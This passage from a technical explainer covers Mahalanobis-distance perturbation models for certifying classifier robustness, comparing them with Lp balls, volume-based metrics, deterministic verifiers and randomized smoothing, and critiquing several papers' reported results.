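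Class labels can improve the matrix, however. *TMVA*, the documentation of a toolkit for multivariate data analysis, describes the total covariance matrix as the sum of a within-class part and a between-class part. The first is the variation of inputs around the mean of their own class, and the second is the variation of the class means around the overall mean. Large differences between the class means lengthen an ellipsoid based on the total covariance in the direction from one class to another.

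The two clusters at −3 and 3 illustrate this. Let each cluster be a class, add a second feature with variance 1 that is unrelated to the class, and suppose that the true label is the sign of the first feature. The within-class variance of the first feature is 1, the between-class variance is 9, and the total variance is 10. For an input at the mean of the positive class, (3, 0), the two matrices give very different results:

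| | Total covariance | Within-class covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-axis along the first feature at ε = 1 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the true boundary | 0.95 | 3 |
| Does the ball with ε = 1 cross the boundary? | Yes | No |

With the total covariance and ε = 1, the perfect classifier is therefore not robust at (3, 0). Any classifier that is robust there must misclassify the part of the ball beyond the boundary. Moving the classes further apart does not fix this. If their means are at −m and m, the distance from a class mean to the boundary under the total covariance is m/√(1 + m²), which is below 1 for every m. Under the within-class covariance, the distance is m, so it grows as the classes separate.

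*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) notes that Mahalanobis anomaly detectors with one covariance matrix for all classes normally use the within-class matrix. This matrix is also the safer choice for robustness, but it does not rule out label changes. In the example, an input at (0.5, 0) is 0.5 from the boundary in within-class distance, so a ball of radius ε = 1 around it crosses the boundary. Variation within a class can also be relevant to the label. Photographs labelled as smiling range from broad grins to faint smiles, and going further in that direction may remove the smile.

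Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but leaves the true score, and hence the true class probabilities, unchanged. If the true score is w*ᵀx and the model's score is ŵᵀx, the perturbation δ must satisfy w*ᵀδ = 0, so only ŵ⊥, the part of ŵ perpendicular to w*, helps the attacker. The paper shows that a consistent attack of L2 size ε exists exactly when ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |ŵᵀx|.

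The same calculation in whitened coordinates gives the condition for a Mahalanobis ball. Let ρ be the correlation between the true score and the model's score over the data, and let r = |ŵᵀx|/√(ŵᵀΣŵ) be the model's ordinary Mahalanobis radius at x. A consistent attack exists exactly when

ε√(1 − ρ²) ≥ r.

If the model's score is proportional to the true score, ρ is 1 and no consistent attack exists at any radius, although r is finite, because every change that flips the prediction also moves the true score. For Gaussian data with mean zero and a model with ρ = 0.9, some change with ε = 1 can flip the prediction on about 68% of inputs, but a consistent attack exists on only about 34%. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed. The share of inputs with a label-preserving attack therefore lies between these two figures.

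The objection is weaker when something other than the features determines the label. Malware is still malware after an attacker pads the file with harmless bytes, however much its features change. Erdemir and colleagues therefore also try the covariance matrix of the harmless files alone, because it steers the changes towards the class the attacker wants to imitate. In their tests, training on Mahalanobis changes improved detection of such attacks. Loan applications are less clear-cut, because a real rise of 20,000 dollars in an applicant's income may change the right decision, while a false claim of the same rise does not. Both changes have the same δ, so no distance between feature vectors can distinguish them.

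### Perception and attackers' costs

Perturbation models often stand for what a person would fail to notice or what an attacker could afford. The data covariance measures neither directly.

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) measured how strong a distortion must be for people to notice it. Participants saw a photograph and a distorted copy, one after the other, and picked the more distorted one. The distortions followed the directions that models of vision predicted to be most and least visible, and the detection threshold was the strength at which a participant chose correctly 75% of the time. These thresholds are specific to a photograph and a direction, whereas a single Σ for the whole dataset cannot capture differences between photographs. Perception is still somewhat related to image statistics. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*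 (2023) uses the probability of an image to predict how sensitive perceptual metrics are to distortions. However, these metrics only approximate human judgements, and the probability of an image depends on much more than a covariance matrix.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) limits the attacker's cost instead of the distance, or lets the attacker spend more on examples that promise a larger gain. Neither the cost nor the gain has to follow the variance of the data. For example, incomes vary widely, but a false payslip can still be expensive.

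When features are correlated, a larger change can have a smaller Mahalanobis length. In the loan table, with its illustrative correlation of 0.5, overstating income alone by one standard deviation has a length of 1.15. Also raising the loan size by half a standard deviation reduces the length to 1, although the attacker has to alter two entries instead of one. The second change is worthwhile if the lender screens out unusual applications. Xu and colleagues simulate such a screen by rejecting every row whose estimated density is below that of 90% of unaltered rows. If the lender has no screen, the attacker has no reason to preserve the correlation, and the easiest attack may lie outside the ellipsoid.

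## How does a Mahalanobis ball compare with Euclidean and other Lp balls?

A Mahalanobis ball and an Lp ball usually overlap without either containing the other, so a certificate for one covers only part of the other. How much of a Mahalanobis certificate carries over to an L2 ball depends on the longest and shortest axes of the Mahalanobis ellipsoid.

### The largest ball inside and the smallest ball outside

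Let λmax and λmin be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ. For every change δ,

‖δ‖₂²/λmax ≤ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ‖δ‖₂²/λmin.

The right-hand inequality shows that a Mahalanobis ball of radius ε contains every change of L2 length at most ε√λmin. The left-hand inequality shows that it contains no change longer than ε√λmax. Neither bound can be improved, because they are the lengths of the ball's shortest and longest semi-axes.

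The dual norm gives the tightest box around the ellipsoid. If w selects only feature i, the maximum ε√(wᵀΣw) becomes ε√Σᵢᵢ, or ε standard deviations of that feature. In the loan table with ε = 0.1, the box allows changes of up to 836 dollars in loan size and 6,164 dollars in income. It also contains combinations that the ellipsoid excludes. The corner where both features rise by the full amount has a Mahalanobis length of 1.15ε, and the corner where one rises and the other falls has a length of 2ε.

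Similar formulas hold for the other Lp balls. In the table below, d is the number of features and s is any list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The dollar figures are for the loan table with ε = 0.1.

| Ball | Largest radius inside the ellipsoid | Smallest radius around the ellipsoid | Loan table (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ε / √(largest diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹) | ε · largest √(sᵀΣs) | 720 and 6,620 |
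| L2 | ε√λmin | ε√λmax | 720 and 6,180 |
| L-infinity | ε / largest √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s) | ε · largest √Σᵢᵢ | 670 and 6,160 |

There are 2^d possible lists s, too many to try when there are many features. In that case, an L-infinity ball of radius ε√(λmin/d) is guaranteed to fit inside the ellipsoid, and an L1 ball of radius ε√(dλmax) is guaranteed to contain it.

### Converting one certificate into another

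A Mahalanobis certificate with radius ε implies an L2 certificate with radius ε√λmin. An L2 certificate with radius r implies a Mahalanobis certificate with radius r/√λmax. Converting a certificate from one distance to the other and back therefore multiplies its radius by √(λmin/λmax). In the loan table, a Mahalanobis radius of 0.1 becomes an L2 radius of 720 dollars, which converts back to a Mahalanobis radius of 0.012. The round trip shrinks the radius by a factor of 10 if λmax/λmin is 100, and by a factor of 100 if it is 10,000.

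These conversions have to hold for every classifier, so they can be very pessimistic for a particular one. The two linear classifiers from the example with correlation 0.8, where the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, show this.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 radius, computed directly | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| L2 radius, converted from Mahalanobis | 0.236 | 0.707 |
| Mahalanobis radius, computed directly | 0.527 | 1.581 |
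| Mahalanobis radius, converted from L2 | 0.527 | 0.527 |

Converting the radius to L2 loses nothing for the classifier that depends only on the direction with the least variance, but loses two thirds of the radius for the classifier that depends only on the direction with the most variance. The reverse is true when converting to Mahalanobis distance. It is therefore better to certify the desired shape directly.

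Converting a certificate between Lp norms also weakens it, but the loss depends on the number of features instead of the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so an L2 certificate with radius 0.5 implies an L-infinity certificate with radius 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

### Equal volume with almost no overlap

Suppose half of the eigenvalues are 100 and the other half are 0.01. The semi-axes of the Mahalanobis ball are then 10ε in half of the principal directions and 0.1ε in the rest. The largest L2 ball inside it has radius 0.1ε, and the smallest one around it has radius 10ε. The L2 ball with the same volume has radius ε, the geometric mean of the semi-axes.

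This equal-volume ball is a poor substitute for the ellipsoid. It allows changes ten times as long as the ellipsoid allows along a low-variance direction, and a tenth as long along a high-variance direction. In 100 dimensions, less than one part in 10³⁵ of either region lies inside the other. A typical point in the ellipsoid has an L2 length of about 7ε, nearly all of it from the high-variance directions.

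### Ranking certificates by containment and by volume

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, propose two ways to compare certified regions of different shapes. Under the first, one certificate is superior to another at an input if both certify the same prediction and the first certificate's region contains the second's. An ellipsoid is therefore superior to a smaller L2 ball if its shortest semi-axis is at least as long as the ball's radius. For two Mahalanobis balls, the one with covariance matrix Σ₁ and radius ε₁ contains the one with Σ₂ and ε₂ exactly when ε₁²Σ₁ − ε₂²Σ₂ has no negative eigenvalue.

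Ranking certificates by containment is safe because the higher-ranked certificate covers every change that the other covers, but it leaves many pairs unranked. In the high-dimensional example, neither the ellipsoid nor any L2 ball with a radius between 0.1ε and 10ε contains the other.

Their other criterion is volume, which can rank any two regions. The volume of a Mahalanobis ball is

V = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · ε^d · √λ₁ · √λ₂ · … · √λ_d,

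where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Because such volumes are extremely large or small in high dimensions, Eiras and colleagues compare proxy radii instead:

R̃ = ε · (√λ₁ · √λ₂ · … · √λ_d)^(1/d).

The proxy radius is the certified radius times the geometric mean of the semi-axis scales √λᵢ, so it equals the radius of the L2 ball with the same volume. It is about 2,110 dollars for the loan ellipsoid with ε = 0.1, and it equals ε in the high-dimensional example. ANCER combines the two criteria by searching for the ellipsoid with the largest proxy radius among those that contain the best L2 ball found at that input.

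Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, where they call it the Alternative Lebesgue Measure (ALM; Lebesgue measure is the mathematical term for volume). They take the volume of a region in which the Lp norm of the rescaled change is at most R, drop the constants that depend only on p and d, and take the d-th root. This gives R times the geometric mean of the scales, which they note is equivalent to the proxy radius. Without these constants, ALM can only compare regions with the same p and d. In 100 dimensions, an L2 ball and an L-infinity ball of radius 1 both have an ALM of 1, although the L-infinity ball has almost 10⁷⁰ times the volume.

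An ALM of 2 does not mean that every change up to length 2 is safe. Hong and colleagues call ALM an auxiliary metric, not a formal guarantee. Yet their formula for certified accuracy at a given ALM requires a correct prediction for every change whose Lp norm is at most the ALM, which the certificate establishes only if all the scales are equal. Their verbal definition, the share of test inputs certified correctly with at least that ALM, is sounder.

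On CIFAR-10, they report a certified accuracy of 65% at an L2 radius of 2.25 and 57% at an ALM of 2.25. These figures cannot come from a single set of certificates, because a region's ALM is never smaller than its L2 radius, so the accuracy at an ALM of 2.25 would be at least 65%. The figures probably come from separately trained systems, since the paper describes one training objective for enlarging the radius and another for enlarging the ALM.

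### Arguments for and against volume

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, call volume the natural scalar measure for the size of anisotropic regions. An ellipsoid's volume depends on all its axes, while the largest L2 ball inside it depends only on the shortest. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states this limitation for certificates based on Gaussian noise, where the L2 radius depends only on the smallest variance of the noise.

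Volume comparisons also do not depend on units. A linear change of features multiplies the volumes of all regions by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. Converting incomes from dollars to cents can change which of two ellipsoids contains the larger L2 ball, but not which has the larger volume. It also doesn't change whether one region contains another.

However, volume does not depend on a region's orientation either. In the high-dimensional example, swapping the semi-axes would make the region extend 10ε in directions where the data hardly vary and 0.1ε in directions where they vary a lot. The proxy radius would still be ε, although the two certificates protect against very different changes.

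The method of Pfrommer and colleagues projects each input onto the leading principal components before classifying it, so changes in the remaining, low-variance directions don't affect the prediction. The certified region is unbounded in those directions, whereas a Mahalanobis ball is shortest in them. When measuring the certified region's volume, Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of possible images. Comparing the two regions by volume lets a gain in low-variance directions make up for a loss in high-variance ones, which makes sense only if both kinds of change matter equally to the user.

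A method can also gain volume by extending the region in directions that hardly affect the classifier. Hong and colleagues trained a network to choose one pattern of noise for a whole dataset. This improved certified accuracy only modestly when measured by L2 radius, but greatly when measured by ALM. They explain that the network can assign little noise to the important pixels and more to the others. Much of the extra volume may therefore cover changes that were unlikely to alter the prediction anyway.

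An ellipsoid can have a large volume even if one of its axes is very short. If all 3,072 semi-axes are equal and one shrinks to a thousandth of its length, the largest L2 ball inside the ellipsoid shrinks by a factor of 1,000. The proxy radius falls by only 0.2%, although an attacker may need only that one direction. If the axis shrinks to zero, the volume is also zero, however long the other axes are. When Niazi and colleagues discard some directions, their ellipsoids therefore have zero volume and contain no L2 ball.

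Volume ratios in high dimensions also make gains look larger than they are. On CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues report a median certified volume 706 orders of magnitude larger than that of an ANCER baseline. In 3,072 dimensions, this is equivalent to stretching a region by a factor of 1.7 in every direction. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the difference of 2,453 orders of magnitude is equivalent to a factor of 6.3. These gains are still substantial, but the proxy radius gives a better sense of their size. For an ellipsoid, the proxy radius is most informative alongside the lengths of the shortest and longest semi-axes.

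### Choosing ε

Mahalanobis distance has no units, so a natural way to judge the size of ε is to compare it with the distance between data points. The mean squared distance of a point from the mean of the data is d. The difference between two independent points has covariance 2Σ, so the mean squared distance between them is the trace of Σ⁻¹ · 2Σ, which is 2d.

One can therefore set ε to a fraction c of √(2d), the typical distance between two points. With c = 0.1, ε is 0.2 for two features, 1.4 for 100 features and 7.8 for a CIFAR-10 image.

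These values look moderate relative to the distance between two points, but they permit large changes in single features. Two random points differ a little in each of many directions, whereas an attacker can spend the whole budget in one. With 100 features and ε = 1.4, the attacker can move any one feature by 1.4 standard deviations, provided that the correlated features move with it. If only that feature moves, the limit is

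ε · √Σᵢᵢ · √(1 − Rᵢ²),

where Rᵢ² is the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression on the other features explains. A feature that the others predict almost perfectly can therefore hardly move alone. If ε stays fixed as d grows, the limits in standard deviations stay comparable, but the ball becomes smaller relative to the distance between data points. A study should state both figures, since neither determines whether the ball is reasonable.

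The distance to another class can also guide the choice of radius. For an attack on a spam detector, Erdemir and colleagues limited the L2 size of changes to half the average distance between spammers and their nearest legitimate users. The same rule works with Mahalanobis distances, although a limit based on an average can still be too large for inputs near the boundary.

Comparing Mahalanobis and L2 methods also requires a rule for matching their radii. In their training experiments, Erdemir and colleagues choose each ε so that the average L2 length of the changes is approximately equal. This is fairer than using the same ε for both, but other rules can give very different radii. In the high-dimensional example, the L2 ball corresponding to the ellipsoid has radius ε when matched by volume, but 7.1ε when matched by the root-mean-square L2 length of random changes on the surface.

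### When equal radii can be compared

Two classifiers can be compared at the same ε if the norm, covariance matrix and feature coordinates are also the same, because both certificates then cover the same changes. If the norms differ, certificates with the same radius can be ranked only if one ball contains the other. At any radius, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L-infinity ball, so the L-infinity certificate is the strongest of the three.

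For Mahalanobis and L2 balls of equal radius, the answer depends on the eigenvalues:

- If all eigenvalues are at most 1, the L2 ball contains the Mahalanobis ball, so the L2 certificate is at least as strong.
- If all are at least 1, the Mahalanobis certificate is at least as strong.
- If some are below 1 and others above, neither ball contains the other.

Using a radius of 0.3 for both balls, Erdemir and colleagues certified the same spam detector on 34.7% of 1,000 spammers with the L2 ball and 80.2% with the Mahalanobis ball. The average lower bound on the margin rose from 1.07 to 2.40, which they interpret as a tighter bound. But tightness can only be compared between bounds for the same set of changes, and these two sets differ. The margin can rise simply because the Mahalanobis ball leaves out the most damaging changes. Their comparison of two networks is sound because it uses the same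 L2 ball for both. The share certified was 34.7% after training on L2 changes and 43.0% after training on Mahalanobis changes.

The same problem affects the image-segmentation results of Niazi and colleagues, where the classifier assigns a class to every pixel. At noise level σ = 0.5, they report a certified accuracy of 26.9% for isotropic smoothing and 84.3% for their own method. Both certified radii are 0.34, but the radius for isotropic smoothing is an L2 length in input units, while the radius for their method is measured in local standard deviations. The higher accuracy shows that predictions remain stable under changes resembling the differences between similar photographs, but it is not evidence of greater robustness to arbitrary changes of length 0.34.

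## How can a deterministic verifier certify a Mahalanobis ball?

A verifier that accepts L2 balls can also certify a Mahalanobis ball, because a linear map turns one into the other. Certifying the Mahalanobis ball directly avoids the looseness from converting an L2 certificate afterwards. How much the verifier can prove depends mostly on how it handles the network's ReLU units.

### Moving the ellipsoid into the first layer

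Every input in the Mahalanobis ball around x has the form

x′ = x + Σ^(1/2)u, with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε.

If the first layer computes W₁x′ + b₁, substituting x′ = x + Σ^(1/2)u gives (W₁Σ^(1/2))u + (W₁x + b₁). It is therefore enough to replace the first weight matrix with W₁Σ^(1/2) and the first bias with W₁x + b₁, then run the verifier on the L2 ball of radius ε around u = 0. This substitution is exact, so a verifier that is exact for L2 balls is also exact for Mahalanobis balls.

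Any matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ can replace Σ^(1/2), even if Σ has no inverse. With a suitable A, u needs at most 499 entries for a local covariance matrix computed from 500 images, however many pixels each image has.

The reduction needs no new mathematics from the user, because auto_LiRPA, an open-source library, derives bounds for any computation written in the machine-learning framework PyTorch. The norm and the radius are settings, as the library's quick-start guide shows. For images, the reduction adds computation. For CIFAR-10, Σ^(1/2) has 3,072² entries, or about 9.4 million, and multiplying by it turns a sparse convolution into a dense layer.

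### The cost of boxes

Some verifiers accept only boxes, which give each entry its own interval. They have to enclose the ellipsoid in a box, and how tightly it fits depends on the coordinates. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The farthest corner of the tightest box in the original coordinates has a Mahalanobis length of ε√(2/(1 − ρ)), which is 3.2ε for a correlation of 0.8 and 14ε for 0.99. The corners of a box around the ball of allowed u have a length of only 1.4ε, whatever the correlation, so the box should come after the change of coordinates. With d features, this length grows to ε√d, so the box is still very loose when there are many features.

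Verifiers based on bound propagation bound each ReLU unit with straight lines above and below it, then work backwards through the network to get a linear function of u that is never larger than the margin. The minimum of a linear function over an L2 ball has an exact formula, so these verifiers don't need to put a box around the input. However, the lines have to be valid for every combination of values in a box around the hidden units' inputs, including combinations that no allowed u can produce.

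*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss with the function −max(u₁, 0) − max(u₂, 0) on the L2 ball of radius 1, where its true minimum is −1.41. Each entry of u lies between −1 and 1, so ordinary bound propagation replaces max(uᵢ, 0) with the line (uᵢ + 1)/2. This gives the lower bound −1 − (u₁ + u₂)/2, whose minimum over the ball is −1.71. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but raises the constant from −1 to −0.71, because u₁ and u₂ cannot both be 1, and so recovers the exact minimum. For a layer with n units, the constant can improve by a factor of up to √n.

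Correlated data can also make SDP-CROWN overestimate the set of inputs to a hidden layer, because it describes that set with a ball or with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the units. The set of values (W₁Σ^(1/2))u is usually a tilted ellipsoid, so the verifier has to enclose it in a larger, aligned one. If W₁ is the identity and two features with equal variance have a correlation of 0.8, the enclosing ellipsoid is three times as wide as the original in the narrow direction.

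*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this loss in the first layer by keeping the tilted ellipsoid itself as a constraint, though later layers still inherit approximations. On five networks trained without limits on how fast their outputs can change, the method improved verified accuracy against L2 changes by 17% to 57.5% over earlier verifiers. It looks like the best match for Mahalanobis balls among these methods, because strong correlations produce the long, tilted sets that it handles better. This is an inference from how the method works, since the reported gains are for L2 adversaries.

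### The linear-programming certificate

Erdemir and colleagues adapt an older certificate by Wong and Kolter to the ellipsoid. The certificate uses a linear program to bound the margin, which is the true class's score minus another class's score. The perturbation δ must satisfy ‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and the aim is to find a positive lower bound on the margin for every other class. The calculation has four steps.

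1. **Bound each unit.** For every ReLU unit, find a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input over all allowed changes. A unit with u ≤ 0 always outputs zero, and a unit with l ≥ 0 passes its input on unchanged.
2. **Relax the other units.** If l is negative and u positive, replace the bent ReLU graph by the smallest triangle that contains it. With l = −1 and u = 3, for example, an input of 0 may now produce any output between 0 and 0.75, although the real unit outputs 0. The relaxed network can do everything that the real one can and more, so a lower bound on its margin also holds for the real network.
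3. **Pass to the dual problem.** The dual of a minimization problem is a maximization problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound, so there is no need to solve it to optimality. Here a feasible solution comes from one backward pass through the network. The pass starts with the difference between the two classes, multiplies by the transposed weights of each layer, and multiplies by u/(u − l) at each relaxed unit. It ends with a vector ν that has one entry per input feature.
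4. **Add up the bound.** The result is a linear estimate of the margin at x, minus a penalty for the relaxed units, minus the largest effect that an allowed change δ can have through νᵀδ.

The limits in step 1 come from the same procedure, applied to one layer after another.

The shape of the perturbation model enters through the last penalty, both in the final bound and in the limits for each layer. For a Mahalanobis ball the penalty is

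ε√(νᵀΣν),

the same dual norm as for a linear classifier, with ν in place of the weights. For an L2 ball it would be ε‖ν‖₂. Switching to the ellipsoid therefore costs almost nothing. The penalty is also the term that the verifier would obtain from the changed first layer.

For a general matrix Ω, the penalty is ε‖(Ωᵀ)⁻¹ν‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This follows from writing νᵀδ as ((Ωᵀ)⁻¹ν)ᵀ(Ωδ). Erdemir and colleagues print Ω⁻¹ instead of (Ωᵀ)⁻¹, which is correct for symmetric matrices but can give false certificates for others. For example, with the two features whose correlation is 0.8, Σ⁻¹ can be factored as UᵀU with U upper triangular. If Ω = U and a linear classifier has weights (1, 0), the norm should be 1, but the printed formula gives 0.6. An input with score 1 would then receive a Mahalanobis radius of 1.67, although its true radius is 1.

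The paper uses Ω = Uᵀ instead of U, which happens to cancel this error because the printed penalty for Uᵀ is exactly ε√(νᵀΣν). If the paper's software follows the printed formulas, its certificates are valid for the Mahalanobis ball, but not for the set ‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ ε.

### The test on spammers

Erdemir and colleagues certified a spam detector that uses 31 numerical features of Twitter accounts, testing it on 1,000 spammers. They tried five regions at ε = 0.3 on two networks, one trained on L2 changes and the other on Mahalanobis changes. Two of the regions are their axis-aligned ellipsoids, one weighted by each feature's correlation with the label and the other by its Shapley value, which measures how much the feature contributes to a prediction.

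| Region | Certified after L2 training | Certified after Mahalanobis training |
|---|---|---|
| L2 ball | 34.72% | 42.95% |
| Ellipsoid weighted by Shapley values | 72.64% | 74.65% |
| Ellipsoid weighted by correlation with the label | 76.8% | 78.38% |
| Mahalanobis ball, covariance of all users | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Mahalanobis ball, covariance of legitimate users | 80.2% | 81.3% |

The regions were probably not equally large, which makes the jump from 34.72% to 80.2% less impressive. Erdemir and colleagues standardized the features, so the covariance matrix Σ of all users has ones on its diagonal. Its determinant is therefore at most 1, and the volume of the Mahalanobis ball is √det(Σ) times the volume of the L2 ball with the same ε. Any correlation between features makes the Mahalanobis ball smaller than the L2 ball. If five separate pairs of the 31 features had a correlation of 0.9 and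 the rest were uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis ball would have 1.6% of the L2 ball's volume. This limit need not hold for the covariance of legitimate users alone, because the standardization does not fix its diagonal.

The sizes of the two weighted ellipsoids are even less clear. In the printed formula, no weight in Ω exceeds 1, so both ellipsoids contain the whole L2 ball. They should then be harder to certify, yet the certified share more than doubled. The experiment probably used a different scale from the formula's. For this test, the researchers give only ε and do not mention matching the regions by size.

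The identical results for the two covariance matrices are also odd. Both ellipsoids may have been so small in the directions that affect the classifier that the allowed changes barely reduced the margin. The certified share would then be close to the share of spammers that the network classifies correctly without any change. Erdemir and colleagues do not report that share for these 1,000 accounts, so this explanation is hard to check.

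The gap between the L2 and Mahalanobis rows may therefore come entirely from the difference between the regions. Mahalanobis training raised the certified share by 8 percentage points for the L2 ball, but by only 1.1 points for the Mahalanobis ball, the region it was meant to protect. The smaller gain is weak evidence of a benefit, because the reported variation for the Mahalanobis ball was 0.56 points for one network and 0.68 for the other.

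### One quadratic constraint for the whole ellipsoid

Linear relaxations treat hidden units one at a time, so they miss the fact that the units depend on each other. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, describe both the inputs and the network with quadratic inequalities, which can relate several units at once. A box needs a separate inequality for each feature, but a Mahalanobis ball needs only one:

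ε² − δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≥ 0.

A ReLU unit with input z and output y is completely described by three conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = zy. Further inequalities link pairs of units. The verifier then uses the S-procedure, a method from control theory, to look for weights such that the margin minus the weighted sum of all constraints is non-negative for every value of the variables. The weights on the inequalities must be non-negative. For any input in the ellipsoid, the constraints hold, so the weighted sum is non-negative and the margin must be too. A quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the weights is therefore a semidefinite program, an optimization problem with a constraint of this kind.

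A linear classifier shows how the method works. Let its score at x be s > 0 and its weights w. With a weight μ on the ellipsoid constraint, the verifier needs

s + wᵀδ − μ(ε² − δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≥ 0 for every δ.

The left side is smallest at δ = −Σw/(2μ), where it equals s − wᵀΣw/(4μ) − με². The best choice of μ is √(wᵀΣw)/(2ε), which turns the condition into s ≥ ε√(wᵀΣw). This gives the exact Mahalanobis radius from the linear case, so describing the ellipsoid by a single quadratic constraint does not loosen the bound. In a deep network, the looseness comes from the ReLU constraints. The user can add more of them for a tighter bound or drop some to save time.

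Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, use the same ellipsoids for random inputs. Given an input with mean μ and covariance Σ, they choose an ellipsoid around μ that contains it with probability at least p. For a Gaussian input with n features, the squared Mahalanobis radius is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. For any other distribution with the same mean and covariance, a squared radius of n/(1 − p) is large enough. A semidefinite program containing Σ⁻¹ then finds an ellipsoid that covers all resulting outputs. If every point in the output ellipsoid gives the same class, the prediction is stable with probability at least p.

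Here Σ describes the uncertainty about one input, not the spread of the dataset, although the mathematics is the same. The guarantee can be very conservative. With 100 features and p = 95%, the network has to be robust at a Mahalanobis radius of 11.15 for Gaussian noise and 44.7 for noise with an unknown distribution. The ellipsoid has to be this large because it must contain 95% of the noise in all directions together. A radius of 1.64 is enough for a linear classifier to keep its prediction under 95% of Gaussian noise, because only noise along one direction can change that prediction.

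### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A much cheaper certificate uses a limit on how fast the margin can change. Suppose that a change of Mahalanobis length t never alters the margin by more than Lt. The number L is a Lipschitz constant, measured in the Mahalanobis norm, and the prediction at x cannot change at any radius below

margin at x / L.

As for a linear classifier, the smallest ratio over all competing classes counts.

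Computing the smallest valid L is hard for a deep network, but any larger value also gives a safe certificate. The simplest upper bound is the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms, the largest factors by which each matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase distances, so they add no factor. For a Mahalanobis ball, only the first factor changes, from ‖W₁‖ to ‖W₁Σ^(1/2)‖. The new factor is at most √λmax‖W₁‖, which is what converting an ordinary L2 constant would give, and it can be much smaller if the first layer puts little weight on high-variance directions.

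A single constant for all inputs has to allow for the steepest part of the network, even if the network is nearly flat around x. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, improve on it for networks with smooth activation functions, which exclude ReLU. Their bounds for L2 balls carry over through the changed first layer. If g is the gradient of the margin at x, and H limits how fast the gradient can change in whitened coordinates, then the margin anywhere in the ellipsoid is at least

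margin at x − ε√(gᵀΣg) − ½Hε².

The term with H turns the gradient-based estimate of the radius into a certificate. Suppose the margin is 1, L is 4, √(gᵀΣg) is 1 and H is 2. The Lipschitz bound certifies radii up to 0.25, and the gradient bound up to 0.62. At large radii the squared term dominates and the Lipschitz bound is better, so Entesari and Fazlyab compute both and keep the tighter one. They also derive a bound that uses second derivatives, with an error term proportional to ε³.

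### Exactness and scale

Chiu and colleagues compared most of these approaches in the SDP-CROWN paper, using L2 balls and 200 test images per network. The table shows the share of images verified and the time per image for a 994-neuron network trained on MNIST handwritten digits and a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,500 neurons. The time listed for the Lipschitz constant, computed as the product of spectral norms, is the total rather than the time per image.

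| Method | Small MNIST network, radius 1 | Large CIFAR-10 network, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack (upper limit) | 54% | 72.5% |
| Full semidefinite program | 53%, 18 minutes | too slow |
| Branch and bound (GCP-CROWN) | 41%, 173 seconds | 6%, 286 seconds |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5%, 2.5 seconds | 63.5%, 73 seconds |
| Lipschitz constant | 29%, 0.02 seconds | 47.5%, 1.2 seconds |
| Linear program | 9%, 75 seconds | too slow |
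| Bound propagation (α-CROWN) | 1.5%, 1.2 seconds | 2.5%, 47 seconds |

On the small network, the full semidefinite program is almost exact, but its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons. Branch and bound splits uncertain ReLU units into "on" and "off" cases and bounds each case separately. With unlimited time it could settle every input, but the number of cases can grow exponentially, and on the large network it verified almost no inputs within its 300-second limit.

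The linear program in the table uses the same triangle relaxation as Erdemir and colleagues' certificate, with the tightest limits on each unit that the relaxation allows. Their faster dual version therefore could not have verified more than 9% of the images on the small network. This suggests that the 34.72% for the L2 ball in the spam test may depend as much on the verifier as on the network, although a classifier with 31 input features is easier to verify than one with 784.

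The ranking may change for Mahalanobis balls. Chiu and colleagues retrained all these networks to have small L2 Lipschitz constants, which favours the Lipschitz certificate and SDP-CROWN. Multiplying the first layer by Σ^(1/2) can undo that advantage, because it enlarges the layer's weights in high-variance directions. For certifying Mahalanobis balls with these two methods, it therefore makes more sense to limit ‖W₁Σ^(1/2)‖ during training than ‖W₁‖.

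## How does randomized smoothing certify a Mahalanobis ball?

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a majority vote. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. If the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the vote provably stays the same within a Mahalanobis ball around the input. The method only has to run f, so it works for any network, including ones far too large for deterministic verifiers.

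### Equal noise in every direction

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard version of randomized smoothing its current form in 2019. They add noise n drawn from N(0, σ²I) to the input x, so the noise is equally strong in all directions. The smoothed classifier g returns the class c for which P(f(x + n) = c) is largest.

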